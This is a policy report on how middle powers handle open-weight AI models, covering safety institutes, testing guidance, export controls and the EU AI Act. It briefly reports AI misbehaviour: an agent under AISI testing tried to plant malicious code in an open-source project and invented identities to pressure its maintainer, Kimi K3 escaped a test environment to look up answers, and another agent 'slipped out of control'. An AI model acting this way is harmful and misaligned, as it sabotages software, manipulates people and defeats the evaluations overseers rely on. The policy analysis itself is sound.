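Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). The government announced its establishment on 31 August, more than two years after Germany had joined other states in promising to support such bodies. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small "nucleus" in Berlin that draws on two existing authorities, the BSI for security expertise and the Federal Network Agency for safety expertise.

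Both agencies are also regulators, which could make developers wary. The Federal Network Agency helps enforce the EU's AI law, so a company that shows DE-AISI an unreleased model may fear that the agency will use the findings against it. The government says the institute will not regulate anyone. Pralle and colleagues would go further by withholding confidential information about individual developers from the two regulators.

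Wählisch, by contrast, worries that DE-AISI could do technically impressive research that changes nothing, because Germany has not settled which authority must act when the institute finds a serious threat. Companies with closed models will want to share less with the institute the more readily its findings lead to enforcement. The institute can study open models without confidential information from the developer, but enforcement is harder because no German authority can recall a model that people have already copied.

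It is also undecided which models the institute will examine. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, though the government plans to widen the remit later. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants a narrow focus on threats to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to cover privacy, employment and healthcare as well. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should examine not only proprietary models but also specialised ones that could help somebody design a pathogen, such as models trained on genomes. Their proposal would extend the remit to open biological tools, but the government has not adopted it.

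On 3 August 2026, Germany's BSI and domestic intelligence service warned of growing dangers in cyberspace from powerful AI after an OpenAI agent had slipped out of control, though they also saw opportunities, according to n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026). *Sicherheitspolitiker warnen vor Risiken offener KI-Modelle* (2026) reported that politicians in the Christian Democratic, Social Democratic and Green parties warned the same day specifically about increasingly capable models that anyone can obtain. Only the politicians' warning can count as an objection to open models, because the agencies' warning is about AI in general.

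Marc Henrichmann, a Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing the intelligence services, appears in the report of the politicians' warning. Two months earlier, after the United States restricted Anthropic's new models, he had called it a critical security dependency that one decision in Washington could determine which AI tools Europeans had, according to osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk*. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict. Stricter limits on open models would leave German authorities more reliant on American services, because open models are the easiest way to reduce that reliance.

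Germany also backs an open model. The SOOFI consortium has released Soofi S, trained mainly on English and German text, and Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* presents it as a way for companies and the public sector to avoid permanent dependence on individual non-European models. Soofi S is a base model, so its developers have not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. This adds less risk than it may seem to, because the consortium ranks Soofi S only among the best open models of its size, and attackers can already get much stronger open models. Germany can therefore consistently support Soofi S and want limits on a model that could do far more damage.

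The BSI has called for binding rules on AI security rather than on the release of models. In October Plattner accused AI companies of being lax about security and said their voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026). She wanted technical regulation to settle who owns an AI system, what its task is and what it may do. An organisation could meet all three demands with a downloaded model. A Bundestag paper is more relevant to release because it discusses safeguards for biological AI models, controls on biological data and export controls.

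Neither the BSI nor DE-AISI appears to have taken a public position on open release by early December 2026. There is no known case of their advice changing Germany's support for open models, or of ministers overruling them on the issue. DE-AISI had existed officially for only three months, so this is very weak evidence of what its experts think.

### Canada and Bengio's argument

Canada's most prominent voice on open release is the scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the Université de Montréal. He has argued for limits on releasing the most capable models, a much narrower position than opposing open weights. Such limits would affect almost none of the models that Canadian universities and small companies use today.

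Bengio also leads the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) describes it as the work of international scientists, with DFKI's chief executive representing Germany. The safety report points out that nobody can recall published weights, but this does not by itself establish Bengio's conclusion about limits.

The disagreement is mostly about where to set the limit. Kimi K3 would already exceed a limit on models that can attack a small, weakly defended company network on their own, but if the limit covered only models that enable a beginner to make a pathogen, the evidence from laboratory trials would not yet justify stopping a release. Enforcement is also a problem for Canada. The strongest open-weight models come from China and the United States, so even a sensible Canadian threshold might apply to hardly any of the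 developers that matter.

Critics of such limits also argue, with good reason, that if only companies can hold the most capable models, a few firms, most of them American, will keep power over them. Those firms' customers saw in June 2026 how suddenly access can end. Supporters can reply that a government could obtain weights under contract, as France's armed forces have done, without their being released to everyone. That works for a state with money and a willing supplier, but it doesn't help a university in a poor country.

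In its paper for the network, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators reporting their findings should be as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, while practising "selective disclosure". They would withhold test questions about hacking or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with details of how they got past a model's safeguards.

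Publishing such details affects open and closed models differently. If an institute finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix them before the institute publishes. A fix will not reach every copy of an open model, so the method stays useful indefinitely, although an attacker who can retrain the model hardly needs it. An institute that follows this advice may know more about an open model than it reveals, so a short public report does not prove that the tests were superficial.

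Canada began working with AISI early. In the Government of Canada's 2024 *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*, the two countries' ministers said they intended their institutes to collaborate. The statement's opening summary is about safe and responsible AI in general.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both fund national open models and run safety institutes. As in Germany, the two policies are compatible, because a model that handles Japanese or Korean well can be valuable to schools and ministries without being near the frontier in hacking or biology. Either country's institute would face a conflict only if a state-funded model became capable enough to fail a misuse test, because it would then be warning the government about a model the government had funded.

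Both countries' cyber authorities have joined Australia's guidance on AI supply chains, and South Korea's intelligence service has warned about DeepSeek's app. The guidance and the warning concern the safe use of models, and they come from security agencies rather than the safety institutes.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT hosted a two-day conference on 7 and 8 July 2026, organised by the Korean AI Safety Institute and ETRI, a state research institute. The ministry's programme, *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026), covered standards, governance, AI agents and practical sessions on attacking models to find their weaknesses. The partners included Microsoft and Google, which sell closed models, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The companies' involvement doesn't show what the Korean AI Safety Institute advises on open models.

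Japan's institute belongs to the network that produced the shared guide, but it wrote none of the three papers that AISI singled out in July. Its view of open release cannot be inferred from either fact.

### Australia, Singapore and India

Australian officials have distinguished between an AI service and the model's weights more explicitly than most, but they did so when addressing what public servants may use. Two Australian states exempt locally run open models from their DeepSeek bans. The Australian AI Safety Institute's best-documented work in 2026 is its agreement with AISI to share research and testing methods.

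Singapore has put much of its effort into practical testing. Its institute's paper for the network covers testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. The paper recommends that evaluators identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and measure both the result and how the system reached it. A bank needs this kind of testing before it offers a chatbot to customers.

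Such a test is not enough to judge an open release, because the bank's filters are part of the system but do not come with the weights. Suppose a chatbot built on an open model refuses every dangerous request in the test. It passes, but somebody who downloads the same model and runs it without the filters may still get the answers. To judge that risk, an institute has to test the bare model and then retrain it. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, an international document on research priorities, does discuss safeguards for open weights.

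Wählisch counts India among the countries that have established an AI safety institute, but India is not one of the network's ten members. The state-backed BharatGen project publishes its model weights, so the government at least supports open models in practice. The network's papers contain no information about what India's institute has advised on open models.

### The network and its first guide

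The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now concentrate on the science of testing.

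They met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as they completed their first guide to good practice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It recommends that they define exactly what they want to measure, choose tests that measure it, try different prompts and settings to bring out the model's full ability, and keep complete records.

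The guide does not yet cover most of the work that open release requires. It excludes tests of safeguards, trials of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, such as an attack on a cyber range, although many of its recommendations apply to them. The members plan to work on agents next.

The guide recommends that evaluators record which company hosted the model they tested, because the same model may have materially different abilities on different hosts, for instance if one has compressed it. This is especially useful for open models, since anybody with enough machines can host one, while a closed model usually has few hosts. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro through other companies' services in July, so a French or Japanese institute that wanted to repeat its results would need to know which services it used.

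The guide also shows why a small institute can struggle to reach definite conclusions. Evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well should not report its score on the same questions, because they have tuned the test to those questions. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result, though it says evaluators with many questions can keep more back. An institute with 70 hacking tasks would have 14 to 21 left for the final result. If a model solved half of 14 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 26 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish most pairs of leading models.

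### Agreements between pairs of governments

Governments have also signed agreements in pairs, and their announcements promise cooperation in broad terms.

| Date | Parties | What they agreed | Open-weight testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2026 | Britain and Australia | Share findings on frontier AI, including cyber attack and defence; exchange staff | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| 30 June 2026 | Britain and Germany | Share testing practice; align research priorities; exchange expertise | Not mentioned in the statement |
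| 17 July 2026 | France and Germany | Cooperate on AI safety and development | Unclear |

The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a memorandum between the two countries' institutes. The institutes are to track how people could use frontier systems to carry out cyber attacks and to strengthen defences. The wording does not exclude open models, so the institutes could test one together.

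Britain and Germany's statement commits ministries as well as institutes. The two governments call an expert understanding of advanced AI "a common strategic interest" in the text, which is reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, used "open by design" to describe the cooperation, not AI models. He meant that other countries could join and that Germany would respect the powers of the EU's AI Office.

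France and Germany have more commercial aims. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that they want to strengthen their shared voice in the global AI market and are already preparing joint projects. Both governments support developers that publish weights, so their partnership would be an obvious place to agree on how to test a European model before release.

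Britain and the United States have gone furthest in cooperating on an actual open model. On 23 July, AISI published its joint test of Kimi K3 with the American institute, the same day it reported on the Seoul meeting. The two institutes had staff and tests ready when a model that worried them appeared. An agreement to exchange good practice can help other institutes prepare in the same way, but it doesn't commit any institute to test the next model.

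### Independence, money and candour

AISI has been unusually forthcoming about open-weight models, publishing advice on managing their risks, an estimate of how far they lag in hacking, and studies of filtered training data. In October 2026 it reported on whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, keeping such a tool private will offer less protection than its developer expects.

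AISI is this candid despite lacking formal independence. It is part of central government and answers to ministers, yet it has published awkward findings about open models that the government broadly favours. It has also disclosed its own mistakes. In July 2026 an AI agent that AISI was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Wählisch notes that AISI had given the agent internet access without actively monitoring it, and that the institute found and disclosed the episode itself.

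Money and staff are a more likely explanation. AISI has about 100 staff. Pralle and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and say it has priority access to computing power and pays better than the rest of the civil service. Proposed budgets for DE-AISI range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, but ordinary German public-sector pay may not attract the experts it needs. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting it up as a company owned by the federal government, because such a company could pay more if parliament allowed it. Ministers would still appoint its director and could give it instructions.

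The computing needed to examine an open model is cheap by comparison. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, an institute would pay about $138,000 to run Kimi K3 continuously for a month on the 64 chips that Moonshot AI recommends. It would cost more to retrain the model as an attacker might, and staff who can do that and recognise a dangerous result are a larger expense than the computing. An institute that holds the weights can also run the whole test on machines with no internet connection, which would have prevented an incident like AISI's.

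The need for access to models gives institutes different incentives with open and closed developers. Wählisch points out that an institute may lose a company's cooperation if it criticises the company too forcefully. Moonshot AI can't withdraw access to Kimi K3 once the weights are public, so even a poorly connected institute can be blunt about it. If fear of losing access were the main reason institutes stay quiet, they would speak most freely about open models. AISI's record fits that prediction, but it also published its findings on Mythos, a closed model. A fair comparison would need staff numbers, budgets and publication records for all eight states' institutes, and DE-AISI has barely had time to publish anything.

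## What a middle power can do about weights published abroad

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published their finding that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reports that Moonshot released the weights four days later. The company had set its deadline before the assessment appeared, so the release does not show that it considered the findings and ignored them. But no middle power could have made it wait, because a company in Beijing does not need permission from the British or Canadian government to publish weights.

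After a model's weights are published abroad, a middle-power government still has some influence over who hosts the model at home, what public bodies buy and perhaps what developers do before the next release.

| Lever | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on domestic developers | Releases by companies such as Mistral | Every foreign developer |
| Conditions for market access | Foreign developers that want customers in the country | Developers that can do without them |
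| Duties on hosts and cloud providers | People who use a hosted copy or rent machines | People with their own machines or a foreign host |
| Procurement | Public bodies and their contractors | Everybody else, including criminals |
| Export controls | Unpublished weights, chips and chipmaking equipment | Weights that anyone can already download |
| Agreements with the United States and China | Developers of the strongest models, before release | Any developer whose government will not sign |

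### Hosts, buyers and borders

Kimi K3's size makes hosting a useful point of control. Few people have the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, so most will use a copy on somebody else's machines. The host can check who its customers are, filter requests and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. Moonshot already sets commercial terms for some hosts. According to TechInformed, its licence requires some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, but not companies that use it internally. A government could impose safety conditions on the same businesses, but these would not cover a gang that rented the chips and installed the weights itself. Only the cloud provider could notice that gang, and it could see who was renting the machines more easily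 than what they were doing.

An article in Lawfare reports that American officials have discussed a much blunter measure, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called sanctions "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this does not justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk. Liability for hosting any Chinese model would also drive away reputable hosts that could monitor for abuse, leaving the weights in use without that monitoring.

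Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work "only at the right chokepoints". The US rule of January 2025 on exporting model weights did not cover published ones, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A middle power could require a licence before a domestic developer publishes a dangerous model. But according to an article in Just Security, such controls would force developers to vet their users, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. Controls on chipmaking equipment can also affect models developed abroad. The Netherlands, home of the company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, can use them to slow the training of future Chinese models. But Commey points out that chip controls cannot stop a laboratory from publishing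 a model it has already trained. Some banned chips also still get through, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

Procurement is easier to use, since a government can refuse to run a model unless its developer has had it retrained to cause harm and then tested. But the developer of a free model loses no sale when a government refuses it. The refusal puts pressure on contractors that build products on the model, and it affects a developer such as Moonshot only if those contractors switch to another model.

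An agreement with Beijing would address the weights where they are published. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Middle powers are not part of that dialogue, so Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would have to bring both countries into a wider agreement. A wider agreement could still lack substance. The Paris summit's declaration of February 2025 had 64 signatories and endorsed open-source AI for the public, but Özcan and colleagues note that it did not address what is different about the most advanced models.

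### The European Union's AI Act

In EU members such as France and Germany, the AI Act already applies to some open-weight models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Moonshot's licence might not qualify for this exemption, because it requires some hosts to make a separate agreement.

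The exemption disappears for a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others, partly on the basis of their capabilities. Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
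- protect the model and its hardware against intruders

A large model can fall below the computing threshold because many such models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter in use for each training token. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives Kimi K3's total size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission's power to designate models is therefore important for models that are good at hacking but efficient enough to stay below it.

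Under the Act's original 2024 timetable, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published Kimi K3. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. That would close the official download page to Europeans, but existing copies would still work.

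The EU AI Act covers foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and its preamble lists direct download as one way of doing so. A company with no European staff, bank account or customers may still decide not to comply. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator in 2025 that EU law did not apply to it.

These duties do not ban open release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies them accepts that developers can hardly monitor an open model, and emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025. A duty to reduce risk could still rule out a release if taken seriously, because a developer whose audit finds a grave danger has no reliable way to reduce it in weights that others can retrain. The Act comes closest to giving middle powers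 the safety evidence before publication that the British committee asked for, but only from developers that care about the European market.

### When one side withholds and another releases

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* offers a way to work out what a European laboratory would achieve by obeying such a rule and keeping a model private. Its central variable, *λ*, is the average yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute for the withheld model by any route. The other main variables are how useful the model is to attackers and defenders, how many defenders a policy reaches, how much casual misuse the policy allows and the one-off loss from an irreversible release. A discount rate, *ρ*, makes later years count for less.

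The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers' *λ* is higher. A group has the capability for a share *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of the discounted future. With Commey's illustrative values, that is 73% for sophisticated attackers and 67% for ordinary defenders. This does not make release the better policy. On the same values, the best policy was to give the model to chosen defenders for 1.72 years before publishing it, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Both beat keeping the model private for good.

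In the model, a foreign release is another route to a substitute, and no second government makes its own choice. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable AI model after five months on average, roughly the lag AISI measured in hacking, that route adds 12/5 = 2.4 to everyone's yearly rate. The table applies this to Commey's figures, with the rate for amateurs set at zero when there is no foreign release.

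| Group | Without the capability after a year, no foreign release | The same, with a foreign release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 39% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 4.5% |
| Amateurs | 100% | 9% |

If the laboratory were the only source, withholding the model would have kept the capability from every amateur for a year. With other sources available, 55% of amateurs would still lack it after three months, but fewer than one in ten would after a year. A middle power that acts alone in withholding a model therefore delays access by a few months, which is useful only if defenders use that time.

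Several of the model's assumptions are questionable. Its constant rate implies an 18% chance that the foreign equivalent appears in the first month, but AISI's measurements suggest almost no chance. Restraint therefore probably protects better at first, and worse later, than the model predicts. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. If the foreign AI can do only 60% of what the withheld one can, withholding still denies everyone the other 40%, which matters most just after a big jump in capability. Finally, Commey assumes that groups find substitutes independently, but a foreign publication reaches all of them on the same day, ending any head start.

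Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding cannot slow that state, so release is better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users, minus the added casual misuse, exceed *ρ* times the irreversible loss. With Commey's values of 0.35 for *ρ* and 0.38 for the loss, the threshold is 0.133. If defenders gain 0.3 and other users 0.1, release is better when added misuse is 0.2 but worse when it is 0.3. The result therefore depends on how much harm amateurs would do, which nobody has measured. Casual misuse also mattered more than how quickly attackers found substitutes across Commey's 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 25% of cases where attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 13% where they were fastest, compared with 2.5% at the lowest level of casual misuse and 38% at the highest.

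### Does restraint only hurt a country's own firms?

If Moonshot will publish its weights anyway, restricting Mistral's releases might only send its users to Moonshot. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would shift global use towards Chinese ones without slowing China. Europe has less market share to lose than the United States, but it also has fewer alternatives of its own. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that six government-backed model projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, build wholly or partly on Mistral's models.

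The argument holds against a rule that stops a European firm from publishing what Chinese firms have already published. It is much weaker against a rule that applies only to capabilities no open model yet has. Under such a rule, a firm behind the frontier only has to do the testing, and once the firm gets ahead, withholding its weights delays other people's access to those capabilities. Another Lawfare article, also about American policy, calls it a fallacy that a country loses ground to China whenever it restricts itself.

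The more ambitious reply is that middle powers can also influence foreign releases through standards, shared tests and buying power. A memo from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, describes middle powers and emerging economies as increasingly "crucial partners, consumers, and suppliers". If Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU all accepted the same audit for public contracts, a developer would have to pass it only once to sell to all of them. That would give Chinese companies seeking foreign business a reason to take part. But this is a proposal, and there is little evidence so far that buying power has changed a release.

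Moonshot's next model provides the best evidence for outside influence, but that evidence is ambiguous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before opening the model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the removal doubled the failure rate. But Kimi K3, the model that had worried the British and American testers, had solved only 33.3%, so the new release was far more capable of hacking even without that material.

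Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7%, so the company was measuring itself against a competitor rather than a fixed safety standard. It did not attribute the decision to the July assessment. Kimi K3 had also drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up answers, and both Washington and Beijing were putting pressure on Chinese developers. At most, we can conclude that shared testing may have helped make hacking ability something a developer has to explain.

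### Signs that open release is narrowing

Beijing may limit overseas access to Chinese weights for its own reasons. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Some observers thought Xi Jinping settled the question when he called for openness in AI in a speech on 17 July. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) disagrees, because Xi also called for security and "controllability" in that speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance these with openness.

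On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft would not cover technology that is already public, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The consultation ran until 15 November.

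It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as a restricted technology, though early signs suggest a permissive approach. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, and that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that companies could carry on "as usual". China also has an industrial reason to keep weights open. The Jamestown Foundation explains that Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a published model, which makes developers less dependent on Nvidia's software.

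Some companies are also becoming more cautious about how they release their strongest models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* raises the possibility that Meta will keep its future frontier models closed, in which case many national projects would need a new base model. Other companies, including Amazon with Ergo, are still opening their models, so this caution is not yet widespread.

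Narrower release would reduce the risk of misuse for middle powers but revive their dependence on a foreign power. China's draft controls cover copies of a Chinese model that run on servers abroad, but foreign customers could still use the model through an app or API. That is sensible if the worry is misuse, because the developer can still monitor a service. But ministries and hospitals wanted open weights so that they could run a copy on their own servers, and they would need a licence from Beijing to do that with the next version.
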